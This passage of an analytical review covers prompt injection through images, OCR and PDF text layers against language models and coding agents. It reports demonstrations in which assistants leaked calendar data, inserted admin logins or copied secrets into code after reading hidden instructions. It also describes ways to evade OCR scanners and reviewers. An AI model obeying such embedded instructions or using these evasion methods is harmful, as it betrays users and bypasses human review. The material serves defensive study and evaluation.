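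Models that are better at reading text in images can also be more vulnerable to instructions printed there. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the printed instructions only 16% to 35% of the time, far less often than most of the other models, and they suggest that it was simply worse at reading text in images. A model that can read more languages can also be attacked in more of them. When they translated the instructions into Chinese, French and Spanish, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24%, but success against the newer GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 87% or 88%.

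GPT-4o's low rates in *Reading Between the Pixels* show that a model can read text in an image well without following the instructions in it. But a failed injection is evidence of resistance only if the model could read the text. If an injection in 6-pixel type fails, the tester should repeat the test at a size the model can certainly read, because the apparent resistance may disappear when the vendor raises the resolution limit.

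## Experiments on OCR and document text layers

A document can reach a language model in three ways, and an attacker has to alter something different in each. A separate OCR program can transcribe the page image, so that the model receives only the transcription. A VLM can read the page image directly. If the file is a PDF with a text layer, a parser can copy the stored characters regardless of how the page looks.

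### One invoice, three amounts

Suppose a bakery receives a PDF invoice for flour. The page lists two deliveries, at $900 and $580, and a total of $1,480. A decorative line runs through the 4 in the total. A fault in the supplier's accounting software left the total from an earlier draft, $1,840, in the text layer.

| Design | What the language model receives | Amount it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Separate OCR program | A transcription with the 4 misread as a 9 | $1,980 |
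| VLM reading the page | The page image | $1,480 |
| Text-layer parser | The stored characters | $1,840 |

The baker sees $1,480 on the screen whichever design the assistant uses. In the first and third designs, the language model might detect that the deliveries don't add up to the total, but it has no page image to check. The VLM is right in this case, though it can also misread a page.

Many products combine these designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give their models both page images and extracted text for at least some PDFs, so a model could receive $1,480 from one and $1,840 from the other.

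### Errors in a separate OCR program's output

*Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) measures how much faulty OCR output worsens the performance of the models that receive it. These models take each piece of text with a rectangle that marks its position on the page, and some also take the image. The researchers altered positions, pixels and text in six combinations. They shifted the rectangles either at random or in directions calculated from the model's internals.

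The table gives the losses for LayoutLMv3, their main model, in percentage points. The first three columns use F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly reported items. The last column uses similarity to the correct answer and covers random shifts only. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for random shifts and the second for calculated ones.

| What changed | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) | Document questions (DocVQA) |
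|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 7.9 / 13.3 | 1.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Positions and pixels | 16.2 / 13.2 | 3.1 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus image damage | 17.8 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Text | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Positions and text | 16.6 / 22.8 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 23.0 / 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Positions, pixels and text | 28.9 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 28.2 | 35.4 |

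The paper's most prominent result is the 29.2-point loss that calculated shifts caused on forms. Random shifts caused a 28.9-point loss in the same test, so knowing the model's internals would have given an attacker almost no advantage there. On receipts, calculated shifts were more effective than random ones.

Altered text did more harm than altered positions on every dataset except forms. A plausible explanation is that the model can often answer a question about a document by copying a string, so an OCR error in that string makes the answer wrong. A form's meaning, however, depends on which answer sits beside which label.

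The damage varied a lot across other models given the same altered documents. LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points on forms, although random changes alone lowered its score by 40.8. ERNIE-Layout never lost more than 7.5. GPT-4.1 mini, which received text and positions but no image, lost 3.4 points on forms and 6.8 on receipts.

These figures don't measure how easily an attacker could cause the errors, because Nguyen Tien and Le edited the words and positions in the datasets' own annotations instead of running a live OCR program. Someone who could edit OCR output directly wouldn't need a clever attack, since they could replace $1,480 with another number. A real attacker usually controls only the image and has to make the OCR program produce the error.

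### AIRRI and the protection of coursework

In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) ran live OCR programs as part of an effort to stop students from running a screenshot of an assignment through OCR and giving the text to a chatbot. Their software turns the assignment into an image that has altered spacing and visual clutter but is meant to stay readable to people.

They ran three OCR systems on nine university assignments, gave the uncorrected transcriptions to ChatGPT, and scored each answer as wrong (0), partly correct (1) or correct (2). The downstream error is the share of the available points that ChatGPT lost.

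| OCR system | Character errors, plain → protected | Downstream error, plain → protected |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% → 55.9% | 5.6% → 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% → 48.1% | 11.1% → 44.4% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% → 100% | 5.6% → 100% |
| All three | not reported | 7.4% → 55.6% |

Tesseract accounts for much of the overall rise in downstream error. Without it, the error rises from 8.3% to 33.3%. These figures come from converting each OCR system's percentages back to points, out of 18 for the nine assignments. One point is 5.6 percentage points for a single system, so the differences between systems are also quite uncertain.

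A student needs only one OCR program that works, so EasyOCR's 22.2% is a better guide than the 55.6% average. Salaun and colleagues did not give the protected images directly to ChatGPT, which is probably what many students would try first.

By contrast, an attacker who wants an invoice misread has to fool the particular system their victim uses, and they can't infer much about other systems from success against Tesseract. The ranking of systems also changes between documents. On a second set of school reading passages, Tesseract made the fewest character errors on protected pages (38.8%) and GOT-OCR2 the most (90.4%), the reverse of the order on the assignments.

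Character errors also predict downstream harm poorly. EasyOCR got more characters wrong than GOT-OCR2 on the protected assignments, yet ChatGPT did better with EasyOCR's text. A model can still understand an essay question with many wrong letters because the surrounding words reveal the meaning. An account number usually has no such context, so one wrong digit can do more harm than many wrong letters in an essay question.

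An empty transcription would score an error rate of exactly 100%, as Tesseract did. A person would easily notice that failure because there would be no text, but could miss a wrong total in a fluent transcription.

There is little evidence that people can read the protected pages. Salaun and colleagues interviewed four readability experts, who all found the vertical stripes readable and the diagonal ones unreadable. The full configuration that produced the results above used diagonal stripes. Students who rely on screen readers would presumably need a separate accessible copy, since these images contain no machine-readable text.

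### Forged answers from VLMs that read the page

When a VLM reads the page itself, an attacker can try to change its answer by slightly altering the pixels. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used this method to attack Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models built to answer questions about documents. They altered 1,000 invoices, each with five questions.

The researchers assumed an attacker who has full access to the model's internals and knows its preprocessing and the exact question. The last assumption can be realistic, because a company's automated invoice system might well ask the same question every time. They had to rebuild each model's resizing step so that their alterations would survive it. They then saved the altered images as ordinary files and tested them on unmodified copies of the models.

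In the targeted attack, the model had to give exactly the answer the attacker chose:

| Part of the page altered | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | nearly 100% | just below 80% |
| One small patch | almost 100% | below 20% |

Donut was harder to attack even though the researchers allowed larger changes to its whole-page images. The success rate fell as they tried to control more answers at once, and for Donut it was already close to zero with two. The model's answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same, so a spot check of the supplier's name and the date would probably miss a forgery.

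The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any text, including amounts of money, but these experiments didn't test that.

They also ran an untargeted attack, which only has to make the answer wrong. It often worked for a single question but didn't carry over to questions the attacker hadn't planned for. Their formula counts as a success any answer that differs from the correct one, which would include answers that were wrong before the attack. Even on unaltered invoices, Pix2Struct scored only 51% and Donut 41% for similarity to the correct answers.

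### Adversarial watermarks on newer models

Larger and newer models can fail in the same way. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) altered only the pixels inside a visible watermark, such as the word "confidential" repeated across a page. They too had access to the model's internals, but they didn't need to know the questions. They tested 1,285 pages with 5,349 questions and counted how often a correct answer became wrong, irrelevant or missing.

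| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of ratings for the altered pages, compared with 99% for clean ones.

Downscaling makes image-scaling attacks possible, but it can weaken the watermark attack. In a smaller test, limiting the longest side of the page to between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels cut the attack's success rate against Qwen from 97.6% to between 16.6% and 25.3%. Against InternVL, the attack still succeeded 48.9% to 67.4% of the time. When the researchers prepared the watermark for several sizes in advance, the success rate against Qwen on resized pages rose to between 22.8% and 40.9%.

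A watermark made for Qwen barely affected InternVL, and vice versa. Transfer was stronger between related models. Images made for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL succeeded 50.1% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter version, compared with 12.1% for ordinary watermarks.

The researchers also attacked MinerU2.5, a VLM that first finds the blocks of text on a page and then reads each one. Its text error, on a scale where 0 is a perfect transcription, rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 with the adversarial one. On a sample of 200 pages, they gave the reading step the block positions from the clean page but kept the altered pixels, and the error fell to 0.07. The model could still read the letters, but the watermark had stopped it from locating the text correctly, so a test that used pre-cropped lines would have missed the problem.

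### An incomplete attack on DeepSeek-OCR

An attacker is unlikely to have access to the internals of a model behind a commercial service. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only submit an image and receive the transcription. The target was DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that specialises in transcribing pages.

The attack hasn't worked so far. None of the nine completed untargeted pages met the success threshold. The targeted tests used Chinese pages, and the completed runs didn't change the transcription.

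The untargeted threshold was extremely strict, however. The researchers compared the transcriptions before and after the attack with

similarity = 2M / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two transcriptions and M is the number of characters in matching blocks. Success required a similarity of 0.05 or less. If an attack changed one digit in a 2,000-character invoice, the similarity would be 2 × 1,999 / 4,000 = 0.9995, and an expensive error would count as a failure. The AIRRI study illustrates the same problem with whole-page measures. In its strongest attack on selected assignment lines, character errors on those lines were 49% to 58%, but no more than 8.1% across the whole page.

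Damaging a transcription seems much easier than rewriting it. Attacks partly succeeded on two demonstration pages, which Sun and colleagues exclude from the results. On one, the model repeated itself, and the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. On the other, the transcription shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151 and never included the phrase the attacker wanted.

The study is an unfinished pilot. The researchers still have to run the comparison methods, controls and repeats. They also haven't measured how much DeepSeek-OCR's output varies when it reads the same clean page ten times, so they can't yet separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation.

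### Why a PDF's text layer can contradict the page

An attacker who controls a document's text layer doesn't need to change any pixels. A PDF stores instructions for drawing shapes on the page and, partly separately, information about which characters those shapes represent. Searching, copying and screen readers rely on the character information. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard doesn't require this information to match the shapes drawn on the page.

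They identified 25 kinds of disagreement in four families. In the first, the file declares different characters from the ones it draws. In the second, it contains text that never becomes visible. In the third, all the words are visible, but the parser puts them in a different order, which can attach an amount to the wrong item. In the fourth, incomplete font information leads parsers to make different guesses. A filter that looks only for hidden text misses disagreements that don't involve any, such as a changed reading order.

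Liu and Ming tested 25 disagreements on 16 PDF tools, and each affected at least one tool. They then gave documents with these disagreements to seven commercial AI services through their APIs, with ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4) of the 25. The test was lenient, since a disagreement counted if it changed the answer in at least one of ten attempts, but most of those that counted changed it in at least eight. In 1,260 control runs without the disagreement, no model gave the false answer.

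The file-processing software seems to matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability but were vulnerable to the same 15. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 through its API. Its web chat was vulnerable to none when the PDF had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but to 21 when it had 120. Liu and Ming infer that the web chat used page images for the shorter files and switched to extracted text for the longest one. The user got no sign of the change, and a tester who tried only short PDFs would have concluded that the product was safe.

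The false content consisted of harmless claims, so the study doesn't measure whether models would obey instructions delivered in this way.

### Detecting hidden instructions in CrackedPDFs

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether software can find hidden instructions in PDFs before they reach a model. A program generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and worksheets, from 14 templates. The researchers derived 29,322 PDFs from these, of which 9,774 contain an instruction that a parser can extract but a reader can't see. The rest are clean files or harmless counterparts that the researchers matched to the injected files, to stop a detector from succeeding merely by recognising traces of the generator.

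The detectors' test set contained 2,919 PDFs whose base documents hadn't appeared in training. The main detector combines the extracted text with features of the PDF's structure, such as text placed off the page. It found 971 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.960. PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made classifier for prompt injections, received only the extracted text and found 25.2% of the injected files.

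That comparison favours the main detector because, unlike PromptGuard, it was trained on files from the same generator. The result still fits the researchers' argument that extraction discards useful evidence, such as whether a sentence was visible on the page. But structure wasn't enough by itself, since the best detector that used only structure had an F1 of 0.651. A simple text-only classifier got a perfect score, which the researchers discount because it relied partly on telltale strings from the generator.

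The published accuracy figures imply that false alarms occurred on about 8% of the 973 harmless counterparts and on none or almost none of the clean originals. Real files can resemble those counterparts. For example, searchable scans usually contain invisible text because scanning software places its OCR output behind the picture of the page.

The detector was much less reliable on some hiding methods it hadn't been trained on. For one that spreads the message across an acrostic, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This result supports the argument *PhantomLint* (2025) makes that a detector shouldn't depend on how the text was hidden.

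Thienpreecha and Subramanian exclude scanned pages and pipelines that rely on OCR so that OCR errors don't affect their test of whether a PDF's structure contains evidence of an attack. A plain scan is an image with no text placement or font information to inspect, so any instruction has to be in the pixels. The 0.960 result therefore doesn't apply to photographed or scanned documents. It also doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the detector.

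A text-layer parser can't read plain scans, which creates a different risk, that the model will make up answers about them. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a text-only pipeline made up answers at rates of up to 86%, depending on the type of question. Adding OCR reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### How much control each design gives an attacker

| Design | What the attacker alters | What they needed in the experiments | What they achieved |
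|---|---|---|---|
| Separate OCR program | The appearance of the text | Control of the image | Garbled or missing text, but no chosen amount |
| VLM reading the page | Pixels across the page, in a patch or in a watermark | The model's internals, and the question too for a chosen answer | Chosen answers on two small models, and wrong answers on newer ones |
| Text-layer parser | The stored characters or their order | Control of the PDF | Chosen false claims in commercial services |

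Of the three, the text layer gives the attacker the most control and requires the least knowledge. It is also the only one through which these studies show an attacker getting chosen false content into current commercial services, although vendors may have changed their file processing since.

The table covers attacks that a reader of the page would miss. When a pipeline processes the page image, with either OCR or a VLM, an attacker can also print an instruction in plain view. Switching from a parser to page images therefore blocks attacks through the text layer but not visible instructions.

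A service that gives a model both page images and extracted text can be attacked through either. Its software could also compare the two before the model answers and flag mismatches, such as the bakery's $1,480 and $1,840.

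## Demonstrations on deployed assistants

An assistant that can open a calendar or edit a code repository can do more harm than one that misreads an invoice. Since August 2025, several groups have used images or documents to make such assistants take actions their users didn't request. These demonstrations include parts of real products that most laboratory tests leave out, such as built-in preprocessing and the permissions users grant. But the groups rarely publish how many attempts failed.

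### The calendar leak through Gemini CLI

Trail of Bits, a security firm, published the best-known demonstration in August 2025. The target was Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. The researchers connected it to Zapier, which lets an assistant operate other applications, such as calendars and email.

In the demonstration, a user gives Gemini CLI an image that looks harmless at full size. Software then shrinks the image, and aliasing makes written instructions appear in the smaller version. Gemini follows them and uses Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, without asking the user's permission.

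The leak depended on three conditions:

| Condition | Where it came from | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic downscaling | The software that prepared the image for Gemini | The instructions would not have appeared |
| No preview of the model view | Gemini CLI's interface | The user could have noticed the instructions |
| Automatic approval of tool calls | Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI | The user could have refused to send the data |

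A preview or confirmation request helps only if the user pays attention to it. Sending the image at full size would have stopped this attack whether or not the user was paying attention.

The attack also required the user to supply the attacker's image, and the assistant needed access to the calendar and a way to send messages out. The researchers had to infer how each product shrank images from its behaviour, and an image made for one pipeline may well fail on another.

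Trail of Bits also reports successful image-scaling attacks on five other systems:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a command-line program called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, but the model received a smaller version, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model processed.

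The post says the problem extends far beyond these systems but names no others. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* repeats the list and adds only that other products are likely to be vulnerable. Everything on the list except Genspark is a Google product or interface, so the demonstration provides little evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's assistants. The post mentions OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's, Claude Code, only as targets of earlier prompt injections.

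The post also doesn't make clear how much harm the attacks did on the other systems. It says the researchers extracted data from "systems including" Gemini CLI, but describes only the calendar leak. It gives no success rate or number of attempts for any product, so readers can't tell how often the attack on Google Assistant worked.

Along with the post, Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, an open-source program that creates and displays image-scaling attacks for the three most common downscaling algorithms. A developer can use it to test a pipeline whose resampling method the vendor hasn't published. It also reduces the skill an attacker needs, though the attacker must still find out which algorithm the target uses.

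### Product flaw or configuration error

Trail of Bits describes the automatic approval as part of Zapier's default configuration, while Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* calls the setting "misconfigured". Trail of Bits ran the demonstration, so its description is more reliable. If it is right, a person could follow the standard setup without realising that they wouldn't be asked to confirm each action.

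Gemini CLI was arguably not to blame for the missing confirmation, since the setting came with another company's connector. But Google can be faulted for letting one setting turn off confirmation for everything a connector did, including sending private data to a stranger.

Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's article includes a response from Google or mentions a fix. Google defended Gemini CLI's general design in 2025 in response to a different flaw, found by the security company Tracebit. That flaw let the tool run commands and send out data without showing the user those commands. Tracebit reported it on June 27, and Google fixed it on July 25.

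According to SC Media, Google said its security model centred on sandboxing, which restricts what the tool can do on the user's computer. It said anyone who chose to work without a sandbox would see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that the tool ran without a sandbox by default.

In both disputes, the vendor offers a safe configuration that many users never select. A sandbox probably wouldn't have prevented the calendar leak, though, because the data was in an online account and left through a tool that had permission to use it.

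In April 2026, Google changed Gemini CLI so that users must explicitly trust a folder before the tool can read configuration files in it (The Hacker News, 2026). The change fixed a separate flaw, in which an attacker's configuration file could lead to code running on the computer. It doesn't affect how Google's software shrinks images. Google doesn't document its resampling method, so developers can't tell from its guides whether the 2025 attack would work on Gemini 4.

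The configuration allowed the calendar data to be sent without a confirmation request. The user and the model received different pictures for a separate reason, and this mismatch also occurred on Gemini's web interface and in Google Assistant. A safer default from Zapier would have given the user a chance to stop the leak, but the instructions would still have reached the model.

### InkJect and near-invisible instructions

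In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells security products for AI systems, announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker puts instructions in an image and places it in a public code repository. A coding assistant later opens the image while working on an ordinary request. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access, and the developer saw no sign of the addition.

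DeepKeep used two methods to evade detection, neither of which depends on downscaling or any other preprocessing step. The first is white or nearly white text on a white background, which a person is unlikely to notice. The letters presumably differ slightly from the background, because a model couldn't read letters of exactly the same colour. The second is text distorted so that an OCR-based security scanner can't read it but the model can. A person who opened the image might well be able to read it too.

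DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Drawing on the company's write-up, Antipov (2026) says in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that all four models followed the instructions in both versions. Davison says success rates varied between models. Both statements can be true if each model complied at least once. Neither article gives a rate or the number of attempts.

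DeepKeep also says that the models would have refused the same instructions if given as ordinary text. This is surprising because *Repeat-After-Me* and Balakrishnan and colleagues both found pictures generally less effective than text.

One possible explanation is that adding a login page is normal work for a coding assistant and doesn't look harmful. Another is that separate text filters, which don't inspect pictures, caused some of the refusals. Determining how much difference the picture made would require success rates for the same instructions in both text and picture form, which are not available.

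DeepKeep's commercial interest is a reason for caution. Its chief technology officer called the results a wake-up call and said that AI systems need "purpose-built security", which the company sells. DeepKeep also has more to gain from publicising successful attacks than from reporting how often they failed. The attack is plausible, since faint printed instructions had already worked on some models in the 2025 cancer study by Clusmann and colleagues, but that earlier result makes it hard to accept DeepKeep's description of InkJect as a new class of vulnerability.

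DeepKeep says it disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither article includes a reply from them.

### Ghostcommit and the image that reviewers skip

The ASSET Research Group, an academic security team, demonstrated a related attack called Ghostcommit in July 2026. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), it starts with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. The pull request adds a policy file and a PNG image containing instructions, and the policy file tells coding agents to consult the image. If the project accepts the changes, an agent may later read the image during an unrelated task. It then copies the project's secret credentials, in disguised form, into the source code, where the attacker can collect them.

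Preprocessing doesn't need to change this image either. The attack works because the agent opens the picture, while people checking a pull request tend to concentrate on the code and some automated reviewers don't look at images at all. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that the review tool CodeRabbit excludes image files by default, and that Bugbot, from the coding tool Cursor, found nothing wrong. Both tools still let the image through after the researchers added the words "malicious prompt injection" and an explicit instruction to read the file of secrets.

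The most useful result concerns the harness, the software around a model that chooses which files it reads and which actions it may take. The ASSET researchers ran the same model, Claude Sonnet, in three coding tools:

| Coding tool | What Claude Sonnet did |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Read the image and wrote the secrets into the source code |
| Antigravity | Read the image and wrote the secrets into the source code |
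| Claude Code | Read the same instructions and refused |

Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested. They concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. A company therefore can't assume an assistant is safe just because its model resisted an attack in another product.

The reason Claude Code did better is less clear. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Sonnet, so it may give the model better instructions for this situation, or Claude Code may place less trust in a project's policy files. Malwarebytes doesn't say how many times the researchers tried each combination. Hyrax describes one complete run with Cursor and Sonnet, which worked on the first try and encoded the whole file of secrets as 311 numbers. Ordinary secret-scanning tools don't convert such numbers back into text, so they would not have flagged them.

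Once a project has accepted Ghostcommit's policy file, an agent has some reason to treat the file as the project's own rules. An image on a random web page lacks this advantage, so the result is weak evidence that an agent would obey an image it had not been told to trust. Malwarebytes' account includes no response from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

### A quiz with an invisible sixth problem

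*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a PDF's text layer caused the mismatch. Howard prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same, each showing five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation with the solutions 3 and 8. He gave each version to Claude and Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

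Both assistants answered the ordinary version correctly and added nothing. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included it for completeness. Codex also noted that the problem wasn't part of the visible quiz, and said it was treating notes addressed to AI as part of the document, not as instructions.

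The text layer contained several other traps, which had much less effect. One was an instruction for the solver to identify its provider and version, another was a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a third was an attempt to make it repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant repeated the phrase, complied with the signing request, or visibly identified itself. The text layer also reversed the order of two questions, but both assistants followed the order on the page.

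Whether the sixth answer counts as a successful attack is debatable. Howard argues that hidden content changed how the assistants interpreted their task, and that the user had authorised only the visible quiz. But the problem was harmless, the user asked for a "complete" answer sheet, and both assistants told the user where the extra problem came from. A teacher would probably prefer that to an assistant that ignored the hidden text without mentioning it.

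A more worrying attack would disguise harmful content as ordinary material. The assistants resisted text that looked like an order to an AI, but they accepted an extra algebra problem because it seemed to belong in the quiz. A false total in an invoice would look equally ordinary. In Liu and Ming's experiments, hidden false claims changed the answers of commercial services, which suggests that this approach can work without any instruction to the model.

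Howard ran each assistant once on each version, producing four answer sheets, which he says aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. He didn't control how either product processed the PDFs, but Claude's explanation suggests that it could compare the text layer with the page, which fits Anthropic's documentation that Claude receives both. Anthropic and OpenAI appear not to have responded publicly.

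### Whether anyone has been attacked this way

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal using an image-scaling attack, or any other manipulated image, to inject instructions into someone's assistant. Some headlines suggest otherwise. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* says in its full headline that hackers "are now" hiding malware in images, but the article describes Trail of Bits' demonstration. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* calls Ghostcommit an "incident", but it was a proof of concept.

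Attackers do already use hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for an assistant that might summarise the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that the person would open it.

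Barracuda gives other real examples, including an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a fake task to change a supplier's payment details. The company lists common hiding methods: HTML comments, text made invisible by page styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. These all hide text in the message's code or characters, so they don't involve image preprocessing. Barracuda doesn't say how widespread the campaign was or report that any assistant followed the instructions.

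Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white-on-white text has also turned up in a US court filing. This is again hidden text in a document, not a manipulated image.

The best count of attacks comes from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent can read. Of the 2,281 pieces of text they found aimed at AI agents, two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents and only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. They found four more attacks in the introductory README files of two million popular projects.

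Some of the 43 attempts may have been unannounced research, because the count includes attempts that sent data to services security researchers often use for testing. These were included because real attackers can use the same services. Automated counts would be far less reliable, since people confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that an AI classifier had labelled as attacks.

The count also covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

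None of this rules out attacks through images. The GitHub study covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an image like Ghostcommit's. An equally large search for image-scaling attacks would be much harder, because the software would have to shrink each picture the way the target system would and then read the result. An investigator who opened a suspicious file at full size might see nothing wrong.

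Attackers may also have little reason to use images yet. Someone sending thousands of phishing emails doesn't know which assistant each recipient uses or how it resizes pictures, while an HTML comment can work on any assistant that reads the raw message. Image attacks make more sense against a single known target. Some attackers already study their targets. In nine of the 43 GitHub attacks, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which means they had read the project's setup first.

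### From one success to a success rate

One recorded success is enough to show that an attack is possible in the configuration tested. Trail of Bits' demonstration is valuable because it provided such a success, connecting a shrunken image to a real leak of private data. By contrast, the agents in Zhao and colleagues' laboratory test rarely acted on the hidden words.

A single success says very little about reliability. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it works n times in a row is

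pⁿ

If an attack succeeds in its only attempt, that result rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Five successes in five attempts would rule out rates below about 55%, and twenty in twenty would rule out rates below about 86%.

This calculation also assumes that the researchers report every attempt. If they try an attack thirty times and publish the one recording that worked, readers can't estimate the success rate from it. Howard reports all four of his runs, but the accounts of the calendar leak and InkJect don't include the number of attempts made before the published successes.

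An attack's success may also depend on details that have little to do with the model. *GitInject* (2026) describes an attack that placed hostile text in a pull request to steal an access token from automated code reviewers. It worked in a test of a Codex-based reviewer and failed against a Claude-based one. It couldn't have worked against the Gemini-based reviewer, whose settings kept the token off the disk, so its failure there doesn't show that Gemini recognised the attack.

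Demonstrations also go out of date. Since the calendar leak and the InkJect tests, vendors have released newer models, and OpenAI has changed its preprocessing so that GPT-6 Astra keeps images at full size by default. Howard's experiment is more recent, from November 2026, but a change to the software that extracts text from PDFs could alter its result even without a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

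## Tests of defences

In published tests, resizing by area averaging has kept attackers from hiding a second picture in an image, so a developer who controls the resizing code can largely solve the original image-scaling problem by using it. Hidden text that survives any resizing kernel, attacks that combine two weaknesses, and visible text are much harder to stop. Most defences against these have been tested against weak attackers or attackers who didn't know about the defence.

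### Safer scaling and repaired pixels

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues tested two ways to protect the scaling step. A developer can switch to area averaging, or keep a vulnerable algorithm and repair the image with a filter first. They considered attackers who knew about the defence and attackers who didn't.

The standard attack treats rows and columns separately, so it doesn't apply to area averaging, which works on whole blocks. The researchers therefore designed two new attacks. One spread small changes across each block, and the other made extreme changes to as few pixels as possible. Both always made the classifier recognise the hidden picture, but neither hid it from people. The attack images averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels in similarity to the originals, where anything below 15 counted as a failure. When the attacker could pick the best-matching source photo for each hidden picture,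 the averages rose to 16 and 12 decibels, but the hidden picture was still visible every time.

With area averaging, the classifier no longer reported the hidden subject, but the remaining noise sometimes kept it from recognising the original one.

Both filters work out which pixels the scaler will use. One replaces each of these pixels with the median of the surrounding pixels, and the other replaces it with a randomly chosen neighbour. The ranges below cover seven combinations of library and scaling algorithm.

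| | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks that still worked | none | none |
| Attack images that got their original label back | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Unaltered images that kept their label | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

An attacker who knows about the filters can also alter the surrounding pixels so that filtering restores the planted value. The median filter withstood this until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing just 20% left obvious traces. Participants in a user study spotted the hidden picture in the vast majority of these images. The few others were so distorted that it was hard to recognise anything specific in them.

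These accuracy figures come from photographs, and the median filter would probably do much worse on documents. Its window is 2β by 2β pixels, where β is the scaling ratio. At a β of 4, the window is 8 pixels square, and a black stroke two pixels wide fills only about a quarter of it. The median is then white, so the filter erases the stroke. Area averaging would only make the stroke fainter, so it is the better choice for a VLM that has to read small print.

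### Detectors and their false alarms

Area averaging can stop an attack without revealing that it happened. A detector can alert the operator and protect a system whose resizing code the operator can't change.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three detectors by majority vote. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares it with the original. The second applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each small area, which tends to expose a hidden picture. The third counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly coarse and fine patterns contribute to the image. Attack images tend to have extra points because the attacker alters pixels at regular intervals.

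Kim and colleagues set the detection thresholds on one image collection and tested them on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from another. Even when they set the thresholds using clean images alone, the three detectors combined were 99.8% accurate, missing 0.2% of attacks and flagging 0.1% of clean images. Each detector took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer. They argue that an attacker would struggle to evade all three detectors at once, but they didn't test this.

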